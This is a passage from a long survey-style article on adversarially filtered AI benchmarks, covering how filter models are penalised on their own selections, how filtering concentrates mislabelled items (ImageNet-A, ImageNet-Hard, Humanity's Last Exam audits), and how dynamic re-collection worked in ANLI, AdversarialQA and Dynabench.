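Stored MMLU answers exist for five of the eight filter models. On the surviving questions, in their original four-option form, these five scored on average 1.68 points lower than expected from other models of similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13B scored 5.4 points below expectation, Llama-2-7B scored 2.0 below, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B each scored about one point below. Yi-6B scored one point above. The stored answers came from different runs than the runs used to filter the questions, so the proof doesn't rule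 out such a gain.

Li compared the filter models' average loss with that of random groups of models that had no role in the filtering. None of the 53,130 random groups lost as much. The evidence is weaker on MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which have up to ten options each. The filter models lost a similar 1.57 points there, but 687 of 5,005 random groups, or about one in seven, lost at least as much.

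MMLU-Pro can also be used to test Phang and colleagues' suggestion that scores near chance scramble rankings. Li compared every pair among 75 models, of which five were filter models and 70 were not derived from any of those five. In 261 of the 2,775 pairs, the model that scored higher on the full MMLU scored lower on the questions that survived filtering. Random selections of questions with the same size and subject mix reversed only 16 to 39 pairs.

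Most of those reversals involved models close to guessing. Thirty-one of the unrelated models scored between 24 and 27 percent on the surviving questions, where guessing scores 25. The filter left the ranking almost unchanged among the 35 models that scored 30 percent or more, clearly above chance. Only seven of their 595 pairs reversed, no more than random selection would produce.

When Li added 79 models that other developers had built from the filter models, 36 reversals were too large to attribute to chance. In all 36, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B. Descendants of Llama-2-7B changed places with unrelated models in 315 of 770 pairs, compared with 34 to 44 pairs on random selections of questions that matched the surviving ones on subject, estimated difficulty and the letter of the right answer.

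Both explanations for changing ranks therefore seem right, for different models. Scores near chance account for much of the reshuffling among unrelated models, while descendants of Llama 2 fell further than that explains. The matched selections were still slightly easier than the surviving questions, and Li couldn't separate the effect of the panel's choices from that of the experts' review, so the vote may not be the only cause. Even so, it would be a strange coincidence if the experts had removed questions that suited Llama 2.

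### Larger and more varied panels

A larger panel reduces the own-vote penalty only if an item can stay when some members solve it. *Humanity's Last Exam* used a much stricter rule. It kept a question with a short exact answer only if every model on the panel got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The panel consisted of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without pictures.

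If an exact-answer question is admitted only when every model on the panel fails it, enlarging the panel puts more models at the same disadvantage without reducing the penalty for any of them. Each model can score above zero on those questions only by answering differently on another attempt.

A rule based on half the panel is fairer to its members but leaves an easier test. *LIME* (2024), a test for models that handle both pictures and text, applies such a rule with ten different open models, to keep any one model's biases from dominating. It drops questions that six or more models answer correctly. Questions that none answers correctly go to GPT-4V and then to people, who look for errors in the questions.

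Using a more varied set of filter models also reduces the penalty on related models. In Li's experiment, spreading the seats over more lines reduced the disadvantage of the line that had held half of them, and the non-voting models of the lines that gained a seat lost at most about a quarter of a point. But Li did not test whether the resulting ranking was more accurate. Phang and colleagues had also suggested combining several filter models, but warned that this would take more compute and would still favour questions that annotators disagree about.

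A varied panel of models can still be weak as a whole. Ovcharov recommends filtering with models from several companies and accepting that fewer questions will remain, but did not try it. Haiku agreed with most of the other models, which suggests that adding them to the filter would have removed relatively little of what GPT-5.6 could exploit. Adding GPT-5.6 itself would have removed much more, though a better model might still exploit what was left.

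In this case, question format mattered more than the choice of filter model. Ovcharov ran the same check on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions whose options, such as "i and iii", refer to numbered statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8 percent with the question hidden. The options mean nothing without the question, so there was no shortcut to filter out.

Rewriting the wrong options worked less well. Ovcharov replaced them with right answers to other questions, and Sonnet's score without seeing the question fell from 38.6 to 16.8 percent. A score that far below chance means the options still contain a clue, because a model could improve its odds by avoiding the one that looks best.

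### Choosing items with one group of models and scoring another

Another remedy is to choose questions with one group of models and test a different group. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this with open models from five families on five benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They divided the models' owners (the people or organisations that had published the models) into two halves. They used the models from one half to choose questions and tested the models from the other half, then swapped the halves.

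Unlike in adversarial filtering, they looked for questions that favour one family over another among models with similar patterns of ability, an effect psychologists call differential item functioning. They kept the half of the questions that showed it least, and preserved the mix of subjects and difficulty.

The overall ranking hardly changed, but the order of closely matched models often did. Zheng and Yang looked at pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other. On four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47 percent of these pairs swapped places, 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random selections of the same size. On WinoGrande, 34 percent swapped, about the same as with random selections. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the new selections weren't simply correcting a bias towards one family. Zheng and Yang don't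 present the new selections as better tests.

For a filtered benchmark, this design removes the own-vote penalty because no model is ever scored on questions it helped to choose. A model's relatives are harder to exclude. Many owners publish their own adaptations of the same Llama model, so dividing the owners can leave one adaptation among the voters and another among the test-takers. Li points out that the part of the penalty due to relatives may therefore remain. Dividing the models by lineage rather than by owner would be safer, if the builders know what each model derives from.

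Another drawback of the design is that models in different halves answer different questions, so their scores can't be compared directly on a single leaderboard. A builder could avoid this by using some models only as voters, but the models best able to find weak questions are often the ones people most want to rank.

### Publishing the votes

If test builders published each model's answer to every candidate item, other researchers could work out which items the filter would have kept without a given model, then score the model on that set. They could also remove a whole line of models at once, which would have settled much of the uncertainty about Llama 2 and MMLU-Pro.

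*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues more broadly for releasing answers item by item. Its team built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record can include the exact prompt and the model's settings. Those details matter for measuring a filter penalty, because the penalty on BigCodeBench fell by two-thirds when the scored answers were different from those used in the filtering vote.

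Undoing a vote also means restoring items that the filter removed, so an archive of finished benchmarks is not enough. Builders would have to release the removed items along with the votes, or at least keep those items. They would also need to save the models' answers when they run the filter, because companies withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with the version of GPT-3 used to filter TruthfulQA.

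If the panel models' votes have been lost, the test set's builders can still name the panel and state the filtering rule. Li recommends reporting results for panel members and their relatives separately from those for other models, and saying whether the scored answers are the same ones used as votes. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter model's own score to show how hard a test is. These steps don't remove the penalty, but they let readers see which comparisons it affects.

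## Does filtering keep hard items or faulty ones?

In any large pool of questions, the answer key is wrong for some. When a capable model answers one of these correctly, the test builder's program marks the answer wrong and keeps the question as if it were hard.

Suppose 20 questions in a pool of 1,000 have the wrong answer key. A filter model that gets 90 percent of the 980 sound questions right fails 98 of them. It also appears to fail the 20 faulty ones, so 118 questions remain, of which 17 percent are faulty. A better filter model that gets 98 percent of the sound questions right fails only about 20 of them, so the 20 faulty questions make up about half of the test.

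| Filter model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the test | Score of a model that always gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 196 | 20 | 9% | 91% |
| 90% | 98 | 20 | 17% | 83% |
| 98% | about 20 | 20 | about 50% | about 50% |
| 99.5% | about 5 | 20 | 80% | 20% |

The last column is a ceiling for later models, unless they repeat the key's mistakes.

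A stronger filter model therefore requires a pool with fewer faulty questions. A builder who wants at most a tenth of the finished test to be faulty can tolerate about 11 wrong answer keys per 1,000 questions with the 90 percent model, but only about two with the 98 percent model. This is a problem because builders who filter against the best models usually want very difficult questions, whose answers are the hardest to check.

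### Filtering photographs whose true labels are known

The example assumes that the filter model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. Finding out what happens with real models requires a pool whose true labels are known. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs now come close, because seven trained annotators have relabelled all of them from scratch, drawing a box around each object that a person would notice at first sight (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*). About 12 percent of the original labels turned out to be wrong. For example, one photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff.

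In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) applied various filters to these photographs and counted the wrong labels among those that remained. The count excludes photographs the annotators were unsure about.

| Filter | Photographs kept | Mislabelled share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | about 25% | 28% |
| Four models all fail (ImageNet-D's rule) | 10.8% | 41.4% |
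| CLIP fails in all 324 framings (ImageNet-Hard's rule) | 3.3% | 53.6% |
| 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers all fail | 3.8% | 61% |

These figures imply that ResNet-50 predicted the wrong label on more than a third of the mislabelled photographs, which is plausible for a network trained on labels collected in the same way. The 66 classifiers together removed about four-fifths of the mislabelled photographs but 98 percent of the correctly labelled ones, so the mislabelled share still rose.

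CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten easily distinguished classes, is closer to the worked example. Only 0.8 percent of its test labels differ from the most common human answer, but the best of Guo's filter models also misclassifies only 0.8 percent of the pictures. The strictest filters using models of this type kept between 13 and 36 pictures, about half of them mislabelled. Language tests seem to behave similarly. Phang and colleagues found that annotators agreed less about the questions left after filtering with stronger models.

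### Mislabelled, ambiguous or merely difficult?

A model's failure looks the same whether the label is wrong, the picture has several defensible answers, or the object is hard to recognise. To tell these cases apart, people have to look at the picture again without assuming the original label is correct.

If human annotators agree on a class other than the labelled one, the label is wrong. If they find the labelled object among others, the picture is ambiguous because the test accepts only one answer. For example, one ImageNet photograph labelled "barbershop" also shows a television, a vase and two clocks, so a model that answers "vase" has not misrecognised anything. If annotators find only the labelled object and models still miss it, the picture is difficult.

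Of the photographs that all 66 classifiers failed, 61 percent had a wrong label, and 26 percent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11 percent showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is the kind of item that builders of hard tests hope to find.

Rechecking a label doesn't always settle whether it is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asked online workers to check them. They confirmed errors in 6 percent of the ImageNet photographs, a figure they treat as a lower bound. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the five workers reached no consensus on about 11 percent of the images. Some labels also take expertise to check. Volkov and colleagues established that a supposed Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder only after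 a reverse image search led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Their verdicts on the original labels match those of an earlier relabelling for only 86 percent of photographs.

However, some of the photographs that filtering keeps are correctly labelled and still hard. Of the 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, Guo found 444 that show only the labelled class according to both relabellings. Thirty-six models that had no part in the filtering scored 22 percent on the full 5,735 and 44 percent on the 444. These 444 are easier than the rest but still hard for these models, and they make up only 8 percent of what the filter kept.

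### How clean are ImageNet-A's labels?

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at 90 percent, which would be impossible if a large share of the labels were wrong. The estimate is for the team's own graduate students, so it isn't an independent check. It also doesn't show whether the other 10 percent comes from human mistakes or wrong labels.

In Guo's check of the labels, one annotator labelled 200 ImageNet-A photographs without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 that the annotator could decide on, 10 percent had a wrong label, with a margin of error from 5 to 16 percent. This is about the same as in ordinary ImageNet. When Guo applied a simplified version of ImageNet-A's filter to ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5 to 24.1 percent. Selection by hand therefore seems to have removed most of the faults that the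 filter would have concentrated in ImageNet-A, although its photographs came from other websites and may have had better labels to begin with. With the 60 undecided photographs included, the error rate could be anywhere from 7 percent, if all of them were sound, to 37 percent, if all were faulty.

Volkov and colleagues used the answers of two very different models to estimate that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's labels, or 5.8 percent, are wrong. When the models agree on an ordinary ImageNet photograph from the same classes, their answer is wrong 2.6 percent of the time. They also agree on 3,541 ImageNet-A photographs, and their answer contradicts the label on 14.8 percent of these. The researchers attribute the difference to wrong labels. This assumes that the models' shared answers are as reliable on ImageNet-A as on ordinary photographs, which is doubtful for a set chosen to be difficult,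 so the true minimum could be lower.

With 10 percent of the labels wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 90 percent. The largest Perception Encoder scores 92.6 percent, and the margin of error could explain the difference. But many of its remaining "mistakes" may be correct answers, and a further gain of a point or two would be hard to interpret.

ImageNet-Hard is much less clean, even though its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. Guo traced about half of the set back to ImageNet's validation photographs and found that, of those with a clear verdict, 32 percent show none of the classes the test accepts as correct. That is more than twice the error rate the builders had estimated for the whole set. ImageNet-A may be cleaner because of how its images were selected. Hendrycks and colleagues had far more candidates than they needed and picked the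 clearest, whereas ImageNet-Hard's builders started with everything the filter had kept and removed what looked doubtful.

### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Far fewer people can check a graduate-level question about hummingbird tendons than a photograph of a dragonfly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, reports more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that the models would fail, of which about 13,000 succeeded. If the writer had the answer wrong in just 4 percent of the attempts, and no model ever gave that wrong answer, 2,800 questions with wrong keys would have passed the filter, making up 22 percent of the 13,000. Reviewers then reduced the number of questions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

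In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, compared the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published research. It judged about 29 percent of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. For example, the answer key gives oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, and that it is probably a solid and perhaps not "noble". That dispute is largely about what the question means, so the question is arguably ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

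In the organisers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers, or 25 percent if one dissenting expert was enough to count. From an audit of 200 questions, the organisers estimated a 15.4 percent rate of disagreement for the whole public set. They argued that a lone reviewer may not know the decades-old paper that proves an answer right. This objection is reasonable, because a question can be hard without being faulty if its correct answer is obscure.

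*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Experts judged the wording, the answer and the worked solution separately, and leading models attempted each question eight times to expose persistent disagreements with the key. This left 668 questions unchanged. Where a fault looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and another group made the final choice, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain "uncertain", for example because the experts could not agree or lacked the necessary knowledge.

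Many of the revisions affect only the worked solution, which isn't scored, so it doesn't follow that nearly three-quarters of the questions had wrong answers. The models' scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose 38 points, from 14.4 to 52.5 percent, on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and ten points on all text-only questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26 percent of the text-only total. Gemini 3 Pro's scores give the same figure.

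Not every change corrected a wrong key, however. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. One question was how often the second model accepts the draft when both are the same model. The original answer, slightly less than always, is true of real machines because of small numerical differences between hardware operations. The revised answer, always, is true of the algorithm, so the question seems ambiguous. Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers as evidence when checking and repairing questions, which may have biased some corrections towards what models tend to say and so inflated the gains.

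### Questions that better models fail more often

Expert audits are slow and expensive. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looks for faulty questions using only a record of which models got which questions right. Better models are more likely to get a sound question right, but the pattern reverses on a mislabelled question, because better models give the true answer and are marked wrong, while weaker ones sometimes pick the wrong answer in the key.

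Item response theory comes from educational testing, where researchers use it to estimate people's abilities and the properties of exam questions together. Land and Bikel used this version:

P(right) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. The chance of being marked right is c for a very weak model and d for a very strong one. A difficult but sound question has a high b and a d close to 1, since a good enough model will get it right. If the answer key is wrong, d is close to 0.

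Land and Bikel estimated the abilities of 114 models from their answers to about 21,000 questions in seven benchmarks. They then fitted the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if the curve with d at 0 fitted better. They flagged 874 questions, of which 81 percent were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious, not counting questions without a clear answer, 95 percent were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 made these judgements after weighing the arguments of several strong models, so the check is not independent of the models' shared beliefs.

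The method can't distinguish a wrong answer key from a valid question that misleads strong models while weak ones guess, so Land and Bikel treat the flagged questions as candidates for human review. They also had to leave out questions that every ordinary language model answered identically, because such questions show no trend with ability. A newly filtered test may consist largely of questions that every available model fails, so this kind of audit becomes useful only after later models start getting some of them right.

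### Stalled scores and scores that are too high

When scores on a filtered test stop rising, the cause may be errors in the answer key rather than the models' limits. On the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, the best of Guo's 103 models scored 62.5 percent. Because 32 percent of the images lack a correct label, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 68 percent, so the best model seems to have almost no room to improve its score. It is worth rescoring the answers before concluding that the key is the cause.

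Guo then accepted only classes that the annotators had found, and left out photographs that contain no ImageNet class. The model's score on the remaining photographs rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 percent. About a quarter of the answers originally marked wrong became correct, but 13 percent of those marked correct became wrong because they named objects that weren't in the picture. The rest of the original errors were still errors under the new labels, so the model had much more room to improve than the ceiling suggested.

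A model can exceed the ceiling by earning points for absent objects. It may have trained on the test's answers or learned the habits that produced the faulty labels. Land and Bikel found an extreme case among reward models, which score other models' responses. On flagged questions about which response is better, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the answer key 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Its training data included 40 million comparisons from public collections, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks. Its developers may also have tuned it towards such benchmarks, and we can't tell from its answers alone which explanation is right.

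On Humanity's Last Exam, the highest score a model could reach through correct answers is about 85 percent based on the organisers' estimate of faulty questions, or nearer 74 percent based on the share of questions that Zhai and colleagues changed. A model that scores higher than that on the original key is worth checking in the same way. Zhai and colleagues have published their corrections, so a tester can count how often the model gives the old, wrong answers.

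## Does collecting new items against each new model keep a test hard?

When models have nearly solved a fixed test set, as the largest encoders have with ImageNet-A, its builders can collect new items against a newer model, a method called dynamic re-collection. Researchers have tried this mostly with language tests, and mostly between 2019 and 2022.

### One round, step by step

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure that many later projects adapted. In its test, ANLI, a statement can follow from a passage, contradict it, or do neither, as in MNLI.

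A crowd worker receives a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and writes a statement for which that answer is right. The current model classifies the statement, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each answer. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model is wrong, the worker explains what might have caused the error. In one case, the passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat. The worker wrote that they are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat, and the model wrongly answered that this follows from the passage.

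Two other people then check the label, and a third settles disagreements. Only checked statements that fooled the model can enter the test set. The training set also includes statements that the model classified correctly. Finally, the team trains a new model on the enlarged data and uses it as the target for the next round.

In round 1 the writers worked against BERT-Large, trained on the ordinary datasets SNLI and MNLI. In round 2 they worked against RoBERTa, trained on those two, a fact-checking dataset, and the round 1 data. Round 3 used RoBERTa with the round 2 data added to its training set, and took passages from news, fiction and speech as well as Wikipedia. For both RoBERTa rounds, the team trained several copies from different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

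### Did each round of ANLI get harder?

The table gives accuracy in percent on each round's test set. Guessing would score 33.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (round 1 filter model) | SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa (round 2 filter model) | the above, fact-checking, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
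| RoBERTa (round 3 filter model) | the above, round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| BERT | everything | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | everything | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | everything | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

Re-collection clearly worked in the short term. The second filter model got 69 percent of round 1 right and only 19 percent of round 2. (It doesn't score zero on its own round because a statement had to fool only one of the copies.)

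The later rounds were particularly hard for RoBERTa. When both models had trained only on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa beat BERT by 48 points on round 1, which people had written to fool BERT. BERT beat RoBERTa by 3.5 points on round 2 and 6.7 on round 3, although RoBERTa is about four points better on MNLI. Phang and colleagues likewise found that RoBERTa-Large scored below chance on these two rounds. With all the training data, RoBERTa led BERT by 16 points on round 1 but by less than one on rounds 2 and 3, where XLNet, which never served as a filter model, beat both. But BERT's and XLNet's scores also fell from round to round, so the difficulty was not specific to RoBERTa.

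Training on a round's own data greatly raises scores on that round. RoBERTa's score on round 2 rose from 19 to 44 percent. Nie and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa that saw only the statements, without the passages. It scored 46 percent on round 2 and 43 percent on round 3, within three points of the model that saw both. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from the writers' habits of phrasing, though the team takes the small difference as a sign of how hard the statements are.

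ANLI stayed hard for several years, whereas SWAG stayed hard for about two months. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on ANLI's round 3, using versions without chat training. None scored above 70 percent, while the best reached 80 to 90 percent on some other tests of the same kind. These models are not descended from RoBERTa, so a fair part of the difficulty had carried over to them.

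Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024, but developers seldom report ANLI scores. Madaan and colleagues found that, among major release papers for large language models, only GPT-3's included any test of this kind. Researchers still use the old rounds. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses round 2, and *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) uses round 3 to study the worked examples in prompts.

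### Three filter models of rising strength

ANLI changed both its filter model and its training data between rounds, and round 3 also changed the kinds of passage. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) isolated the filter model's effect better by using the same procedure with three models. Workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. The question counted as a success if the model's answer shared too few words with the worker's.

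The three filter models were the older BiDAF, then BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. All three were trained on SQuAD, a large standard set of reading-comprehension questions. The resulting dataset, AdversarialQA, has 12,000 questions written against each model, including 1,000 for testing.

No filter model answered any question in its own set exactly right. Bartolo and colleagues then retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. On average, the retrained copies of BiDAF got 12 percent right, BERT 19 percent, and RoBERTa 16 percent. Similarly, a retrained ResNet-50 got 17 percent right on the ImageNet images that the original had misclassified, so retraining has a similar effect in two quite different fields.

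The next table shows the percentage of exactly right answers for each model on each set, after retraining on SQuAD alone. BERT's 24.4 percent on its own set comes from different training runs than the 19 percent above.

| Model | Ordinary SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 56.7 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| BERT | 74.8 | 46.4 | 24.4 | 17.3 |
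| RoBERTa | 73.2 | 48.9 | 31.3 | 16.1 |
| People | – | 62.6 | 63.9 | 58.7 |

RoBERTa scores 6.9 points higher than BERT on the questions written against BERT, and 1.2 points lower on those written against RoBERTa. The questions written against BiDAF give a more neutral comparison because neither model helped select them. RoBERTa leads by 2.5 points on these, close to the midpoint of the other two results. A model therefore seems to lose about four points when an earlier copy of it was the filter model, on top of the general rise in difficulty. Each test set has 1,000 questions, so chance could shift this estimate by a point or two.

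Even BiDAF, the weakest model, does slightly worse on the questions written against stronger models. People's scores also fall, from 78.5 percent on questions written against BiDAF to 73.7 percent on those written against RoBERTa, on a more lenient measure that gives credit for overlapping words. The share of questions that none of three checkers could answer as the writer intended rose from 12 to 17 percent. The team removed those questions from the test sets, but the trend suggests that a stronger filter model leads writers to produce more obscure or disputable questions, as well as ones that need better reading.

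The set written against the weakest model, BiDAF, also became outdated first. After training on SQuAD and all three new sets, RoBERTa scored 59.8 percent on the BiDAF questions, just below the human score of 62.6. On the questions written against RoBERTa, it scored only 41.6 percent, compared with 58.7 for people.

### Questions about photographs

Sheng, Singh and colleagues applied the method to pictures in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021). Workers wrote questions about photographs to try to fool MoViE+MCAN, which had won a 2020 visual question answering competition. Of 75,669 questions, 28,522 fooled the model and passed a check by other people. One question was about the brand of a television. The correct answer was LG, but three models that had not been used to collect the questions answered Sony or Samsung.

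MoViE+MCAN scored 74 percent on an ordinary test and 10 percent on AdVQA. A copy trained from a different random seed scored 27 percent on AdVQA, about the same as most other models, and people scored 91 percent. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the workers who wrote the questions had partly learned the weaknesses of one copy of the model.

However, the result doesn't show that other copies of the same design had no disadvantage. A program that ignores the picture and gives the most common answer for each type of question ("no" for yes-or-no questions, "2" for numbers) also scores 27 percent. When nearly every model scores about as well as such a program, a disadvantage for one of them is hard to detect. The best model, M4C, scored 33.5 percent and, unlike the others, can read text in a picture. It had scored lower than many of them on the ordinary test, so AdVQA revealed a useful skill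 that had counted for little there.

### Dynabench and twenty rounds in a row

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) described a website meant to make repeated collection routine. On the site, also called Dynabench, people try to fool a current model and other people check the results. Facebook's AI laboratory built it with several universities, and it began with four tasks: judging whether a statement follows from a passage, answering questions, recognising positive or negative opinions, and detecting hate speech.

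The team also proposed a different score for a model, the share of people's attempts that fool it and pass the check. Attempts that the model handles correctly count in its favour, so a model used as the filter doesn't automatically get zero.

The hate speech task had already been through four rounds. Each round's text was harder for the models, but later models made fewer errors when people tried to fool them. The last model also scored 94 percent on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, so the improvement extended beyond text written for the project.

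*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended the platform by letting researchers upload a model for it to test directly, and *Dynatask* (2022) added a framework for creating new tasks. But collecting new items against each new model did not become the normal way to test language models. The 2026 papers use even the ANLI rounds as fixed tests, although ANLI's makers had hoped the test would keep changing.

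Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran many more rounds, 20 in all, at about a day each. They used only ten passages so that the model could improve quickly. One group of workers wrote statements against a RoBERTa model that the team retrained after every round. A second group wrote against a RoBERTa model that never changed, and a third wrote without any model. Each group wrote 11,000 statements.

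The unchanged model was about as easy to fool at the end as at the beginning. The retrained model became harder to fool, though workers could still fool it in round 20. Collecting new items against the retrained model therefore kept producing hard items, but workers needed more attempts to find each one.

Wallace and colleagues then trained models on each group's statements and tested them on about 1,000 new statements that researchers had written without a model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the best model. By round 20, the best model was the one trained on statements written against the retrained RoBERTa. It was 84.4 percent accurate and made 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was about 79 percent accurate. People scored 93.2 percent. The advantage also appeared with another model, ALBERT, but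 not on established tests that used other passages.

### When do further rounds stop helping?

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) study mathematically whether repeated collection keeps producing better models, when the models are judged on a fixed population of items that represents the whole task.

In each round, developers train a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data. People then find the items in the population that this model gets wrong, and the organisers mix them in equal parts with the original data and the errors from earlier rounds. Developers train the next model on this mixture. At the end, all the models vote on each answer.

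Three rounds are enough for a large improvement. Take ε = 1 percent, and let the original data match the population. The first model gets at most 1 percent of the population wrong. Half of the second model's data consists of those errors. To keep its overall error at 1 percent, it can get at most 2 percent of either half wrong, so at most 0.02 percent of the population fools both models. The third model has three equal parts to learn and can get at most 3 percent of any part wrong. It therefore shares at most 0.03 percent with the first model and 0.06 percent with the second, which may itself be wrong on up to 2 percent of the population. The vote fails only where at least two models are wrong:

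error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

With ε at 1 percent, this is 0.11 percent, about a ninth of what a single model is sure to achieve.

Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds are not guaranteed to reduce the error much more. On some tasks, the vote's error can stay at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds follow and however the organisers weight them. This is because each new round makes the earlier ones a smaller part of the data, so a model can forget them with little effect on its overall error. With 100 equal parts, a model could fail everything in one part and still have only 1 percent error overall. A more elaborate design, which nests three-round sequences inside a larger sequence, lowers the error to the order of ε³ but takes nine rounds of collection.

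The theory assumes that people find a fair sample of all the errors, that data is unlimited, and that a perfect classifier exists. Real projects have none of these advantages, which makes the negative result more discouraging. But the result describes the worst case, and more favorable sequences can do better. The theory also keeps ε constant, whereas much of the progress on real tests came from replacing one kind of model with a better one, as ANLI did with BERT and RoBERTa.

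The researchers also simulated the process on CIFAR-10 and SNLI, using only items that one model had classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. The error levelled off above zero on both datasets. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, re-collecting items helped only after the fourth round. The findings are compatible because the theorem allows for good sequences, and Wallace and colleagues trained a single model instead of taking a vote.

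People can still find failures after a stall in this sense, so the test doesn't become easy, but some of those failures may already have been fixed in an earlier model.

Faulty labels cause a worse problem. Suppose each item has two possible answers and 4 percent of the population has random labels. Any model will be marked wrong on about half of those, or 2 percent of the population. If it also makes real errors on 1 percent of the population, two-thirds of the collected failures come from random labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that randomly labeled items can become a substantial share of the data when they are more common than the model's permitted errors. ANLI's human checks seem to have prevented this. When an expert reviewed 500 items from each round, only 3 or 4 percent were ambiguous or had a debatable label.

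### Can a test of failures lose sight of the ability?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting current models' failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. Part of their objection is that a new model can rank first by making different errors rather than fewer. A developer could even do this deliberately by avoiding the filter model's training data.

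They also object that such a test loses coverage. If the filter model handles negation well, few questions about negation will survive, so a later model that is bad at negation loses almost no points. The test then no longer measures the whole ability it is named after. They point out that anyone can build a test on which a given imperfect model scores zero by collecting its errors.

They would rather have large, carefully labelled tests that cover the whole task. But the number of items needed is a serious obstacle when models are already good. Detecting an improvement from 98 to 98.1 percent takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80 to 81 percent. They estimate that 500,000 items with ten human labels each would cost more than a million dollars.

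Kiela and colleagues, writing in the same month, anticipated much of this. They recommend using several different models as filters, and scoring new models on the latest round, every earlier round and good fixed tests. They also argue that the worst cases matter more than the average when people rely on a system for something critical. They concede that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet, but note that ANLI's results did not differ dramatically between models. BERT and RoBERTa changed places between rounds, however, which weakens that last point.

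Keeping the earlier rounds helps with forgetting but only partly with coverage, because those rounds contain only items that some earlier filter model got wrong. Skills that every filter model had mastered would still be missing, and only a test built without a filter can restore them. The defence therefore depends on the proposal to include fixed tests.

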